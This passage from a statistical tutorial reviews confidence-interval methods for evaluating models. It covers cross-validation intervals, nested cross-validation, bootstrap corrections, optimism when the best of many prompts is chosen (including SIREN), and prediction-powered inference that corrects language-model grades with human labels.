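- The influence values have an upper bound, so neither class can become vanishingly rare.
- The influence function of the trained model settles down to that of some fixed model, which need not be a good one.

LeDell and colleagues tested the intervals with 10-fold cross-validation of a lasso logistic regression, which shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. Ten predictors were related to the outcome, and up to 190 others were noise. They simulated 5,000 datasets for each setting.

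| Cases | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 500 | 87.8% to 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 92.3% to 93.1% |
| 5,000 or more | 93.7% to 95.0% |

Coverage at 500 cases was lowest with the most noise predictors. LeDell and colleagues describe the standard errors in small samples as slightly conservative, but their own figures show that they were too small. With 500 cases and 200 predictors, the average standard error was 0.024, while the actual standard deviation of the cross-validated AUC was 0.038. An error that large would normally reduce coverage to about 78%, but the measured coverage was 87.8%. This is probably because part of the 0.038 comes from variation in the fold models' true AUC, and the random target varies with it. The same interval would have lower coverage for θ_proc, which is fixed.

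LeDell and colleagues also tried a percentile bootstrap that repeats the whole cross-validation on each resample, using 1,000 cases and ten predictors. Coverage was 90.6% with 100 resamples, 93.0% with 200, 92.9% with 300 and 95.8% with 400, compared with 92.8% for the influence-function interval. They conclude that at least 400 resamples are necessary, which would take 4,000 model fits, compared with ten for the influence-function method. The bootstrap does need much more computation, but the threshold of 400 is doubtful. Going from 300 to 400 resamples should hardly change coverage, and with 1,000 simulated datasets per figure, some of the jump may be chance.

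### Stable learning algorithms

*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Bayle and colleagues, 2020) proves a central limit theorem for any metric that averages a loss over cases. The theorem also targets θ_folds, but it allows leave-one-out cross-validation and doesn't require the trained model to converge to a fixed model.

It does require stability. The loss stability γ measures how much a model's loss on a test case, minus the model's own true average loss, changes when one training case is replaced with a new one and the model is retrained. It is the average of the squared change in this difference. Subtracting the true average matters because a change that raises all the losses equally also raises θ_folds, so it does no harm.

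Bayle and colleagues show that √n times the error in the cross-validated score behaves like a normalized sum of independent contributions, one per case, plus a remainder whose variance is at most

1.5 × n(1 − 1/K)γ.

The remainder is negligible if this bound is small compared with σ², the variance between cases in their expected loss. For many algorithms, such as stochastic gradient descent under standard conditions and methods that minimize a strongly convex loss, γ is of order 1/n², so the bound shrinks like 1/n. The one-nearest-neighbour method can also be stable enough, even though it memorizes its training data. With a fixed number of folds, such as ten, weaker conditions suffice.

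The within-fold variance estimator computes the variance of the losses in each fold and averages the results, and the all-pairs estimator computes the variance of all n losses around the overall mean. Leave-one-out cross-validation requires the all-pairs estimator because each fold has only one case, so its within-fold variance can't be computed.

For accuracy, the all-pairs estimate is p̂(1 − p̂), so the interval for the team's 200 messages is the ordinary Wald interval, 0.858 to 0.942. The naive interval is therefore right in large samples, provided the algorithm is stable and the target is the average accuracy of the ten fold models.

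In experiments on particle-physics and flight-delay data, with 700 to 11,000 training cases, these intervals had close to 95% coverage and were shorter than the popular alternatives. Bayle and colleagues had deliberately chosen stable settings, such as strong regularization for neural networks and shallow trees for random forests. When they repeated some experiments with weaker regularization and deeper trees, intervals for a single algorithm were still good, but tests of whether one algorithm beat another gave false positives more than the intended 5% of the time.

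Instability more easily invalidates intervals for comparisons between algorithms, because stability has to be judged relative to σ², which is much smaller for a paired difference between similar algorithms. Instability that is negligible for one algorithm's error can therefore be large for the difference. Bayle and colleagues leave open whether practical intervals exist when stability fails. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) is a more recent treatment of this approach.

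### Undercoverage in small samples

The main objection to these results is that hardly anyone wants to know θ_folds, since the team will discard the ten filters and deploy an eleventh, trained on all 200 messages. Bates and colleagues therefore measured how often the naive interval contains θ_model or θ_proc. In their opening example, a lasso logistic regression is fit to 90 cases with 1,000 predictors, only four of which matter. Intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% missed 31% of the time, and they would have to be about 1.6 times as long to reach 90% coverage.

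This is consistent with the theorem of Bayle and colleagues, because the target is different and the algorithm may well be unstable with so many predictors and so few cases. Bates and colleagues say it is unclear how the large-sample theory relates to samples this small. The problem also occurs with fewer predictors. For ordinary linear regression with 20 predictors, the naive interval had poor coverage until there were about 400 cases.

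Bias also contributes to the miscoverage, because each fold model trains on 90% of the data and is usually a little worse than the final model. In a version of the 90-case example with correlated predictors, the true error rate averaged 25.6% and the cross-validated estimate averaged 27.5%. About 20% of the 90% intervals lay entirely above the true error rate and 10% lay entirely below it, when each figure should have been 5%.

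### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues estimate the error of cross-validation by checking it against data that it didn't use. Set one fold aside and run cross-validation on the others to get an estimate Ê. Then train a model on all of those other folds and let ē be its average loss on the fold set aside. If θ is this model's true error,

E(Ê − ē)² = E(Ê − θ)² + E(ē − θ)².

There is no cross term because, for given training data, ē is an unbiased estimate of θ from fresh cases. The analyst can observe the left-hand side and can estimate the last term, the sampling variance of an ordinary test score, from the losses in the fold. Subtracting the second from the first gives E(Ê − θ)², the mean squared error of cross-validation.

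The full procedure is:

1. Divide the data at random into K folds.
2. For each fold, run cross-validation on the other K − 1 folds, train a model on all of them, and score it on the fold set aside.
3. Record the squared gap (Ê − ē)² and the estimated variance of ē.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with many random divisions. Average the squared gaps and subtract the average variance.
5. Multiply the result by (K − 1)/K, to allow for the smaller sample, and take the square root. This is the standard error.

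The procedure also corrects the interval for bias. It trains some models on K − 2 folds and others on K − 1, and the difference between their scores shows how much the extra training data helps.

The subtraction in step 4 is noisy. Suppose there are 100 cases, ten folds and an error rate of 0.3. The variance of ē is about 0.21/10 = 0.021. If the average squared gap is 0.0245, the estimated mean squared error is 0.0035, a small difference between two much larger numbers. Bates and colleagues used 200 random divisions, which requires about 20,000 model fits with ten folds. They also kept the standard error between the naive value and √K times that value, since chance could otherwise make the estimated mean squared error negative.

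The table shows coverage of θ_model for nominal 90% intervals. The last column is the average length of the nested interval divided by that of the naive one.

| Simulation | Naive | Nested | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 100 cases, 20 predictors, weaker signal | 82% | 92% | 1.23 |
| Same, stronger signal | 86% | 95% | 1.47 |
| Lasso logistic regression, 90 cases, 1,000 predictors | 72% | 87% | 1.53 |
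| Same, 200 cases | 79% | 92% | 1.66 |
| Lasso linear regression, 50 cases, 500 predictors | 78% | 88% | 1.27 |
| Same, 100 cases | 73% | 95% | 1.89 |

Nested cross-validation does clearly better in every row, though it sometimes overcovers. A single 80/20 split would give intervals about 2.2 times as long as the naive ones, because only a fifth of the cases contribute to the score.

Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem doesn't rule out this method, because the method trains many extra models and estimates a mean squared error instead of the variance of a single run. The method is designed for θ_model. Bates and colleagues admit that they chose this target partly because they could estimate the error for it, and that they didn't know how to do the same for θ_proc.

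### A bootstrap with fewer refits

*Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) targets θ_proc for training sets of a chosen size m. The score is the average over several hundred random splits into m training cases and n − m test cases. In principle, the analyst could draw bootstrap resamples of the data, repeat all the splits on each one, and take the standard deviation of the results.

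When cross-validation is repeated on each bootstrap resample, copies of the same case can end up in both the training set and the test set. In a linear regression example with 90 cases, this overlap and the smaller number of distinct training cases together made the bootstrapped error too low by 0.8 standard deviations. The method also takes a lot of computation, since 400 resamples with 200 splits each require 80,000 model fits.

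Cai and colleagues solve the first problem by splitting the original cases before applying the bootstrap weights, so that all copies of a case stay on the same side. To reduce the cost, they separate two sources of variation. The score from split k of resample b is

θ_bk = θ₀ + ε_b + ε_bk,

where ε_b is the effect of the resample and ε_bk is the effect of the split. This is a random-effects model. Only the variance of ε_b, written σ², belongs in the standard error, because it reflects how the score would change with new data. The split variance, τ², is a nuisance that averaging over many splits would remove. With S splits per resample, the averages for the resamples have variance σ² + τ²/S, so the analyst can estimate τ² and subtract its share:

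1. Draw a bootstrap weight for every case, equal to the number of times it appears in the resample.
2. Split the original cases at random into training and test sets, keeping their weights. The training set is somewhat larger than m, because only about 63% of its cases will have a weight above zero.
3. Train the model, record its score on the test set, and repeat step 2 for 10 to 20 splits.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for about 400 resamples.
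5. Compute σ̂² = (variance of the resample averages) − (average variance between splits of the same resample)/S.
6. Multiply σ̂² by 1 − 0.368 × (training-set size)/n, to allow for the missing training cases. The interval is the original cross-validated score ± 1.96 times the square root of the result.

In the linear regression example, τ² is about 20 times σ². With 20 splits per resample, the averages would therefore have twice the variance they should, and the standard error would be about 41% too large without the subtraction. With 200 splits, it would still be 5% too large. The subtraction removes this excess with only 8,000 fits. Cai and colleagues also show that the best number of splits per resample is roughly τ²/σ², whatever the total number of fits.

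If 8,000 fits are still too many, the analyst can use 20 resamples with 25 splits each, or 500 fits. The estimate σ̂² is then noisy, so 1.96 is too small a multiplier. Cai and colleagues find a larger one by resampling the 20 rows of scores, recomputing σ̂² each time and measuring how much it varies. Like Student's t distribution, this adjustment accounts for the noise in σ̂², and it requires no further training.

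The method was tested on 1,000 simulated datasets of 90 cases each, with mean absolute error as the metric. The ranges below cover training sizes from 40 to 80.

| Method | Fits | Coverage, 10 predictors | Coverage, 1,000 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 resamples, multiplier 1.96 | 8,000 | 93.3% to 96.9% | 97.0% to 98.6% |
| 20 resamples, multiplier 1.96 | 500 | 89.8% to 95.2% | 95.3% to 97.5% |
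| 20 resamples, larger multiplier | 500 | 96.7% to 98.4% | 98.4% to 99.5% |

The larger multiplier lengthens the typical interval by 11% to 37% with 10 predictors and by 15% to 23% with 1,000. With 1,000 predictors, the intervals cover too often, which suggests that even those from 8,000 fits are often longer than necessary. If the errors are normal, an interval with 98% coverage is about 19% too long.

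With 10 predictors, the intervals also contained θ_model 92.5% of the time. The standard deviation between datasets was 0.073 for the cross-validated error and only 0.025 for the final model's true error. The two errors were almost independent, so an interval for θ_model needs to be only about 6% longer than one for θ_proc. Intervals from nested cross-validation contained θ_model 91% of the time in the same simulation.

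Unlike nested cross-validation, the bootstrap works for metrics that aren't averages of per-case losses, such as AUC. The theory assumes that the fitted parameters are asymptotically linear. The lasso doesn't satisfy this assumption, so the results with 1,000 predictors provide only empirical support.

### A benchmark of 13 methods

*Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* reports the largest comparison among these sources. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues tested 13 interval methods on 19 data sources, using up to 10,000 cases and seven learning algorithms, including random forests, boosted trees and a neural network. For each combination, they generated 500 datasets and measured the true error on 100,000 further cases. The experiments took more than 135 years of processor time.

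Two of the methods that did well were older proposals by Nadeau and Bengio. The corrected resampled-t method trains on a random 90% of the cases, tests on the other 10%, and repeats this J times. If the J scores were independent, the variance of their average would be their sample variance times 1/J. The correction replaces 1/J with

1/J + (test cases)/(training cases).

With 25 splits, the factor is 0.04 + 0.111 = 0.151 instead of 0.04, so the standard error is 1.94 times as large. This amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.1 between any two scores. The correction is a heuristic with no proof of correct coverage, but it prevents an analyst from shrinking the interval indefinitely by adding splits.

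The conservative-Z method divides the data into two halves and runs repeated splits on each. The halves share no cases, so their scores are independent, and half the squared difference between them estimates the variance of one score. The method averages this estimate over several random divisions. It usually overestimates the variance, because each half has only n/2 cases and the reported score uses all n.

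| Method | Model fits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One 90/10 split | 1 | Coverage about 4 points too low, long intervals |
| 10-fold cross-validation, naive standard error | 10 | Short intervals, coverage somewhat too low |
| Corrected resampled-t, 25 splits | 25 | Recommended for more than 100 cases |
| Conservative-Z, 10 divisions, 5 splits per half | 105 | Recommended for more than 100 cases, slightly longer intervals |
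| Conservative-Z, 25 divisions, 10 splits per half | 510 | Recommended for up to 100 cases |
| Nested cross-validation, 25 repetitions, 5 folds | 625 | Recommended for up to 100 cases |

The naive interval had stable coverage of θ_folds, as the theory predicts. But for decision trees and random forests, its coverage of θ_model and θ_proc fell as the datasets grew. These algorithms were still improving with more data, so the fold models remained worse than the final model while the interval kept getting shorter. Using more folds reduces this bias, but for decision trees it lowered coverage further. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues suspect that untuned trees are too sensitive to single training cases, which would violate the stability condition. For every method, coverage of θ_model was similar to coverage of θ_proc.

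None of the bootstrap methods made the final list. That isn't strong evidence against the two-stage bootstrap, because the comparison used at most 200 outer resamples and its developers recommend at least 1,000. The comparison didn't include the method of Cai and colleagues.

The averages also leave out three data sources on which every method did very poorly with the standard losses. Their outcomes had extreme outliers or heavy tails, or their predictors were highly correlated. Coverage improved considerably with a loss that limits the effect of outliers. Analysts with data like these should expect worse coverage than the recommendations suggest, whichever method they choose.

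Nested cross-validation with only three repetitions did notably worse on the tuned neural network, where almost every standard error had hit one of the limits that Bates and colleagues impose. More repetitions might have fixed this, but Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues didn't test them because the method already needed more computation than the corrected resampled-t. They also excluded AUC and F1. The corrected resampled-t and conservative-Z methods could be applied to both metrics, since they need only one score per split, but the benchmark doesn't show how good their coverage would be.

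## Scores after model selection or automatic grading

Many reported scores depend on a second estimate. A team may try fifty prompts and report the best score, so it has also used the data to choose the prompt. Or a language model may grade the answers, so the score depends on the grader's error rate. The usual confidence intervals don't account for this second estimate.

Influence functions show what is missing. Suppose the score depends on an extra quantity η, such as the grader's average error, and the tester estimates η from the same cases. Each case then affects the score directly and also through η:

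total influence = φ(z) + D × φ_η(z),

where φ_η is the influence function of the estimate of η and D is the rate at which the score changes with η. The standard error needs the squares of these totals. Leaving out the second term usually makes the interval too short, but it can make it too long if the two terms partly cancel. The training influence in the section on training procedures was a term of this kind.

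### Why the best of many looks too good

Suppose two spam filters both have a true accuracy of 0.90. On a given test, each scores 0.88 or 0.92 with equal probability, independently of the other. The higher score is 0.92 unless both filters score 0.88, which happens a quarter of the time. The winner's reported score therefore averages 0.91, although either filter would average 0.90 on new messages.

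The problem grows with the number of candidates. With ten such filters making independent errors on 200 messages, the best score averages about 0.931. If the interval for one filter lies entirely above the true accuracy 2.5% of the time, the interval for the best of ten does so 22% of the time (1 − 0.975¹⁰). The best score overstates accuracy by less when the filters tend to fail on the same messages. A correlation of 0.5 between their scores reduces the overstatement by about 30%.

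The bias arises even when the candidates differ in quality. In every sample, the highest observed score is at least as high as the observed score of the truly best candidate, so its average over samples is at least as high as the best true score.

Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues prove the same result with Jensen's inequality in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017). They cite earlier experiments in which the optimism in AUC was often between 5% and 10% when there were fewer than 100 cases. With many configurations and few cases, this optimism usually outweighs the pessimistic bias of cross-validation.

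### Bootstrapping the choice

The standard remedy is to repeat the whole selection inside each fold of an outer cross-validation. This is also called nested cross-validation, but it serves a different purpose from the method of Bates and colleagues. With ten folds and 100 configurations, it trains 10,011 models, compared with 1,001 for selection alone. Tsamardinos and colleagues avoid the extra training by resampling stored predictions:

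1. Cross-validate every configuration once, and store its prediction for each case from the model that did not train on that case.
2. Draw n cases with replacement, and choose the configuration with the best score on them.
3. Score that configuration on the cases left out of the draw.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times. The average is the corrected score, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

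Each repetition uses different cases to choose the winner and to score it, so luck in step 2 does not inflate the winner's score. The method works for any metric, although AUC requires the fold models' scores to be on comparable scales.

Tsamardinos and colleagues describe the intervals in their experiments on real data as accurate or somewhat conservative. Step 3 probably explains the extra length. If the same configuration always wins, each result is an average over a random 36.8% of the cases, and these averages have a standard deviation of √(1/0.368 − 1) = 1.31 times the ordinary standard error. The extra length also gives some protection against the dependence between cross-validated scores, which resampling stored predictions cannot measure.

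### SIREN: scoring a shortlist of prompts

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, treat selection with influence functions. Their method, SIREN, is for teams that use a search program to find a good prompt or pipeline for a language model. It starts when the search is over and has left a shortlist of K candidates. The team freezes the shortlist and collects M evaluation items that the search never used. Then it takes these steps:

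1. Split the items at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
2. Compute each candidate's average score on the scoring half, S₁ to S_K, and turn these into weights that add up to 1: q_k = exp(S_k/τ) / Σ exp(S_l/τ).
3. Compute each candidate's average on the held-out half, T₁ to T_K, and combine them into Σ q_k T_k.
4. Repeat with other random splits (the experiments use ten) and average the results.

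The constant τ sets how evenly the candidates share the weight, from nearly all of it on the best candidate when τ is small to equal weights when τ is large. The weighted score is the expected score of a team that picks one candidate at random, using the weights as probabilities.

An item affects the result in two ways. In the held-out half it changes the scores, and in the scoring half it changes the weights. For a single split with two candidates, the contributions of item i are

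- held-out half: (M/held-out items) × [q₁(Z₁ − T₁) + q₂(Z₂ − T₂)]
- scoring half: (M/scoring items) × (T₁ − T₂) × (q₁q₂/τ) × [(Z₁ − S₁) − (Z₂ − S₂)]

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the candidates' scores on that item. The factor q₁q₂/τ is the derivative of the first weight with respect to the gap S₁ − S₂.

Suppose there are 200 items and τ is 0.1. Prompt A scores 0.70 on the scoring half and 0.68 on the held-out half, and prompt B scores 0.60 and 0.62. The weights are 0.731 for A and 0.269 for B, so the combined score is 0.664. A held-out item that both prompts answer correctly contributes 2 × (1 − 0.664) = 0.67. A scoring item that only A answers correctly contributes 2 × 0.06 × 1.97 × 0.9 = 0.21, because it moves weight towards A, which does better on the held-out items. A scoring item that only B answers correctly contributes −0.26. An interval that treated the weights as fixed would set both scoring-item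 contributions to zero.

SIREN averages each item's contributions over the splits, because an item falls in different halves in different splits. It then applies the multiplier bootstrap to these averages, with 2,000 draws. It uses the same multipliers for every model and search budget, which gives intervals for differences between scores and bands that cover all the scores at once.

### Coverage and speed

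Zhang and colleagues simulated 2,000 evaluations per setting, with 100 to 2,000 items, 2 to 10 candidates and τ = 0.1. Coverage was between 93.9% and 95.9%. Using five splits instead of one shortened the intervals by 22%, but using ten shortened them by only another 4%, since the extra splits reuse the same items.

They also compared SIREN with an ordinary bootstrap that resamples the items and repeats all the splits each time. The average interval lengths agreed to within 0.8%, and both methods had coverage close to 95%. For 500 items and ten candidates, SIREN took 7.5 milliseconds and the item bootstrap took 281, 37.6 times as long. The time saved adds up across many models and budgets, but the item bootstrap is fast enough for a single comparison and requires no derivatives.

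Another simulation gave every candidate the same true score of about 0.596 and used 500 items. Reporting the best score on the same items that chose it produced this optimism:

| Candidates | Best score minus true score | SIREN minus true score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.5 points | −0.2 points |
| 10 | +3.1 points | +0.1 points |
| 50 | +4.0 points | −0.3 points |

A system with 50 candidate prompts beat an equally good system with three in 94% of trials, so a leaderboard of best scores partly ranks teams by how many prompts they tried.

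### Why a hard choice breaks the interval

Most teams pick the top candidate, which is the limit as τ goes to zero. The derivative of the weights is then zero when one candidate leads, because a small enough change in the scores doesn't change the winner. At an exact tie, the weights jump and have no derivative. In the example, the formula would give every scoring item a contribution of zero, even though a different scoring half could make B the winner and change the result from 0.68 to 0.62.

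Zhang and colleagues tested this with two candidates and 500 items. When the candidates were equally good, the hard choice had 93.6% coverage, because it didn't matter which one was chosen. Coverage fell to 89.8% when the true gap was about 4 percentage points, because the winner still changed between samples and the gap was large enough for this to matter. With larger gaps, the winner became stable and coverage recovered. The estimated standard error was up to 15% too small, which by itself would reduce coverage to about 90%. Coverage with the soft weights was between 93.7% and 96.0% throughout.

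Using soft weights only when the winner often changed between splits raised coverage from 89.8% to 93.5% at the gap where the hard choice did worst. Coverage was still only 92.8% at a smaller gap, because switching between soft weights and the hard choice is itself discontinuous.

### What the SIREN score describes

The soft weights make the interval valid by changing the estimand. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1 in their experiments on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so this makes the weights almost equal. If one prompt on a shortlist of ten has an accuracy of 0.32 and the other nine have 0.20, the best prompt gets a weight of 11% instead of an equal 10%. The SIREN score is then close to the average accuracy of the shortlist, whereas a team usually wants to know the accuracy of the prompt it is about to deploy.

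In the paper's main comparison, for one search method on the mathematics questions, the winner's score averaged 3.06 points above the soft-rule reference value, while SIREN's average error was almost zero. Most of that 3.06-point gap need not be optimism. In one extreme case, with the model Qwen2.5-7B, the winning prompt scored 0.324 and the soft-rule reference was 0.213. When the winner was chosen on half the items and scored on the other half, the average score over ten splits was 0.323. The best prompt's score was therefore accurate, and the reference was low because the other prompts performed badly.

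Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the methods have different targets. When they compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the plain winner and 0.24 for SIREN. With more than 1,000 evaluation items and at most ten candidates, selection produced little optimistic bias to correct.

The guarantee also applies only to the frozen shortlist. Running the search again could produce different prompts, and the interval doesn't account for that variation. The guarantee doesn't hold if a team looks at the results, adds a candidate and evaluates again on the same items. A team that needs only the score of one selected prompt can choose that prompt using some of the items and compute an ordinary interval from the rest.

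### Combining machine grades with human labels

Automatic grading has a similar problem. Suppose a language model grades 2,000 answers and marks 84% of them correct. The usual interval is 0.824 to 0.856, but it describes the share that the grader would mark correct, which may differ from the share that people would. To find out, the team picks 200 of the answers at random and has people grade them too:

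| | Grader: correct | Grader: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: correct | 156 | 4 | 160 |
| Human: wrong | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

On these answers, the grader's average is 0.86 and the human average is 0.80, so the grader scores 0.06 too high on average. Subtracting this from 0.84 gives 0.78. The 0.06 is itself an estimate from only 200 answers, and including its uncertainty raises the standard error from 0.008 to 0.023.

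Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes this correction and includes its uncertainty. A later version multiplies the correction by a weight ω. With n human-labelled cases and N others, the estimate of a mean is

θ̂ = Ȳₙ + ω(f̄ₙ₊ₙ′ − f̄ₙ), with n′ = N,

where Ȳₙ is the average human grade, f̄ₙ is the average machine grade on the same n cases, and f̄ₙ₊ₙ′ is the average machine grade on all n + N cases. If the labelled cases happen to be easier than the rest, the machine grades reveal this and the formula lowers the estimate. The best weight is the covariance between human and machine grades divided by the variance of the machine grades. The variance is then

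(variance of human grades/n) × [1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)],

where ρ is the correlation between human and machine grades.

In the example, ω is 0.76 and ρ² is 0.44. The estimate is 0.80 + 0.76 × (0.84 − 0.86) = 0.785, with a standard error of 0.022. The interval is 0.742 to 0.828, compared with 0.745 to 0.855 from the human labels alone. The 1,800 extra machine grades reduce the variance by 40%, so the estimate from 200 human labels is as precise as one from about 331 human labels alone. Unlimited machine grades would raise that number only to about 357, because the variance can't fall below 1 − ρ² times its original value.

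In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared five language-model configurations on 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5's grades as the trusted labels in place of human ones. The usual uncorrected 95% intervals from a cheaper grader contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. A bootstrap that included the uncertainty in the correction restored coverage to about 95%. When only 5% of the items had trusted labels, this uncertainty made up about 90% of the total variance.

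A correction learned on one model's answers may fail on another's. Landesberg and Narayan learned a correction on their base model, and it gave scores that were too high by 0.31 on average for a deliberately unhelpful configuration. They recommend checking the correction on a small labelled sample from each new configuration and reporting no corrected score if the check fails.

### AUC and other classifier metrics

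Zou and colleagues extend the method to any asymptotically linear estimate. The tester computes the metric three times, once with human labels on the n labelled cases and twice with machine labels, on those n cases and on all n + N. The estimate has the same form as before:

θ̂ = (metric with human labels) + ω × (machine-label metric on all cases − machine-label metric on the n cases).

The weight ω is now the average of φφ_f divided by the average of φ_f², where φ is a case's influence computed with its human label and φ_f is its influence computed with its machine label. The variance formula stays the same, except that ρ is now the correlation between φ and φ_f. The original method covered estimates that minimize an average loss, and AUC is not usually defined that way.

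Machine labels can be probabilities. If the grader gives a message a 0.7 probability of being spam, the message counts as 0.7 of a positive and 0.3 of a negative. For recall, the machine-label metric is the sum of the spam probabilities over the messages that the filter flags, divided by their sum over all messages. For AUC, each pair of messages gets a weight equal to the probability that the first is spam times the probability that the second is not.

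Zou and colleagues simulated 1,000 labelled cases with 2,500 repetitions and found coverage close to nominal for the mean, recall, false-positive rate and AUC. Better graders gave shorter intervals. Machine labels that were pure noise gave no gain for the mean or AUC but still reduced the variance for recall and the false-positive rate. The unlabelled cases help there because they show how many scores lie above the threshold, regardless of their labels.

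A model's own predicted probabilities can serve as the machine labels for estimating its recall or AUC, and the human labels correct any bias. This fails for squared error because a model compared with its own predictions always has zero error, so the correction is also zero.

### Tests on uncorrected grades

Researchers often check that an automatic grader agrees well with people and then run ordinary tests on its grades. Arawjo simulated this practice for two or more conditions with no true difference. For ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, false positives were most common when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually consider excellent. The false-positive rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For right-or-wrong grades, better agreement reduced false positives, but one grader with chance-corrected agreement of 0.81 still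 produced them about 37% of the time.

High agreement can make a biased grader more misleading, because a significance test compares a difference with the noise around it. Suppose a grader favours long answers and one system writes longer ones. The false difference in scores may not be detectable if the grader is noisy, but a more consistent grader with the same preference makes it statistically significant. Collecting more machine grades has the same effect.

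Arawjo gives an example with 860 real student essays on four topics. The average grade from six language models had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human grades, which researchers call substantial agreement. A test for a difference between topics gave p = 0.0002 on the machine grades, but p = 0.47 on trained raters' grades for all the essays. The corrected test, using 30 human labels per topic, gave p = 0.31. Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, it found a difference 5.0% of the time. Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that such errors happen but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

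Arawjo corrected nine standard tests in this way, including rank-based ones, and their false-positive rates stayed near 5% across about 2,000 simulated scenarios for each test. The gain in power depends on the grader. With ρ² = 0.4, adding machine grades increases power about as much as having 1.5 times as many human labels. For example, 30 human labels and 300 machine grades give only about as much power as 47 human labels. When ρ² is below 0.2, the grader is hardly worth using.

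### Random labels and enough of them

The correction assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of all the cases. If people label only the answers that look suspicious, the correction applies the grader's error on those answers to all the others. It also assumes that the labelled cases weren't used to tune the grader. A team that adjusts the grading prompt after seeing the grader's mistakes on those cases will underestimate the grader's error on other cases, so Arawjo recommends a separate set for tuning.

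A team can label some cases more often than others, such as long answers, if it knows each case's probability of getting a label and divides each labelled case's contribution by that probability. When the probabilities are unknown, the team has to estimate them, and Zou and colleagues show that this adds another term to the influence function. The term can reduce the variance because, if long answers happen to get more labels than planned, the estimated probabilities correct for the imbalance, unlike the planned ones. When the term does reduce the variance, an interval that omits it is too wide.

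With few human labels, both the grader's error and the weight ω are uncertain, and the corrected estimate can be worse than one from the human labels alone. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition, and evalstats reports no corrected statistics below 15. When labels are few, evalstats also pulls the estimated weight towards a more stable value, which can reduce power somewhat if the grader is very good.

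If the grader matches people on every answer in a small labelled sample, its estimated error and the estimated uncertainty in that error are both zero, as with 50 successes in 50 trials. With 30 labelled answers, the grader could still disagree with people on almost 10% of all answers. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled cases per condition, one where the grader is slightly too generous and one where it is slightly too strict.
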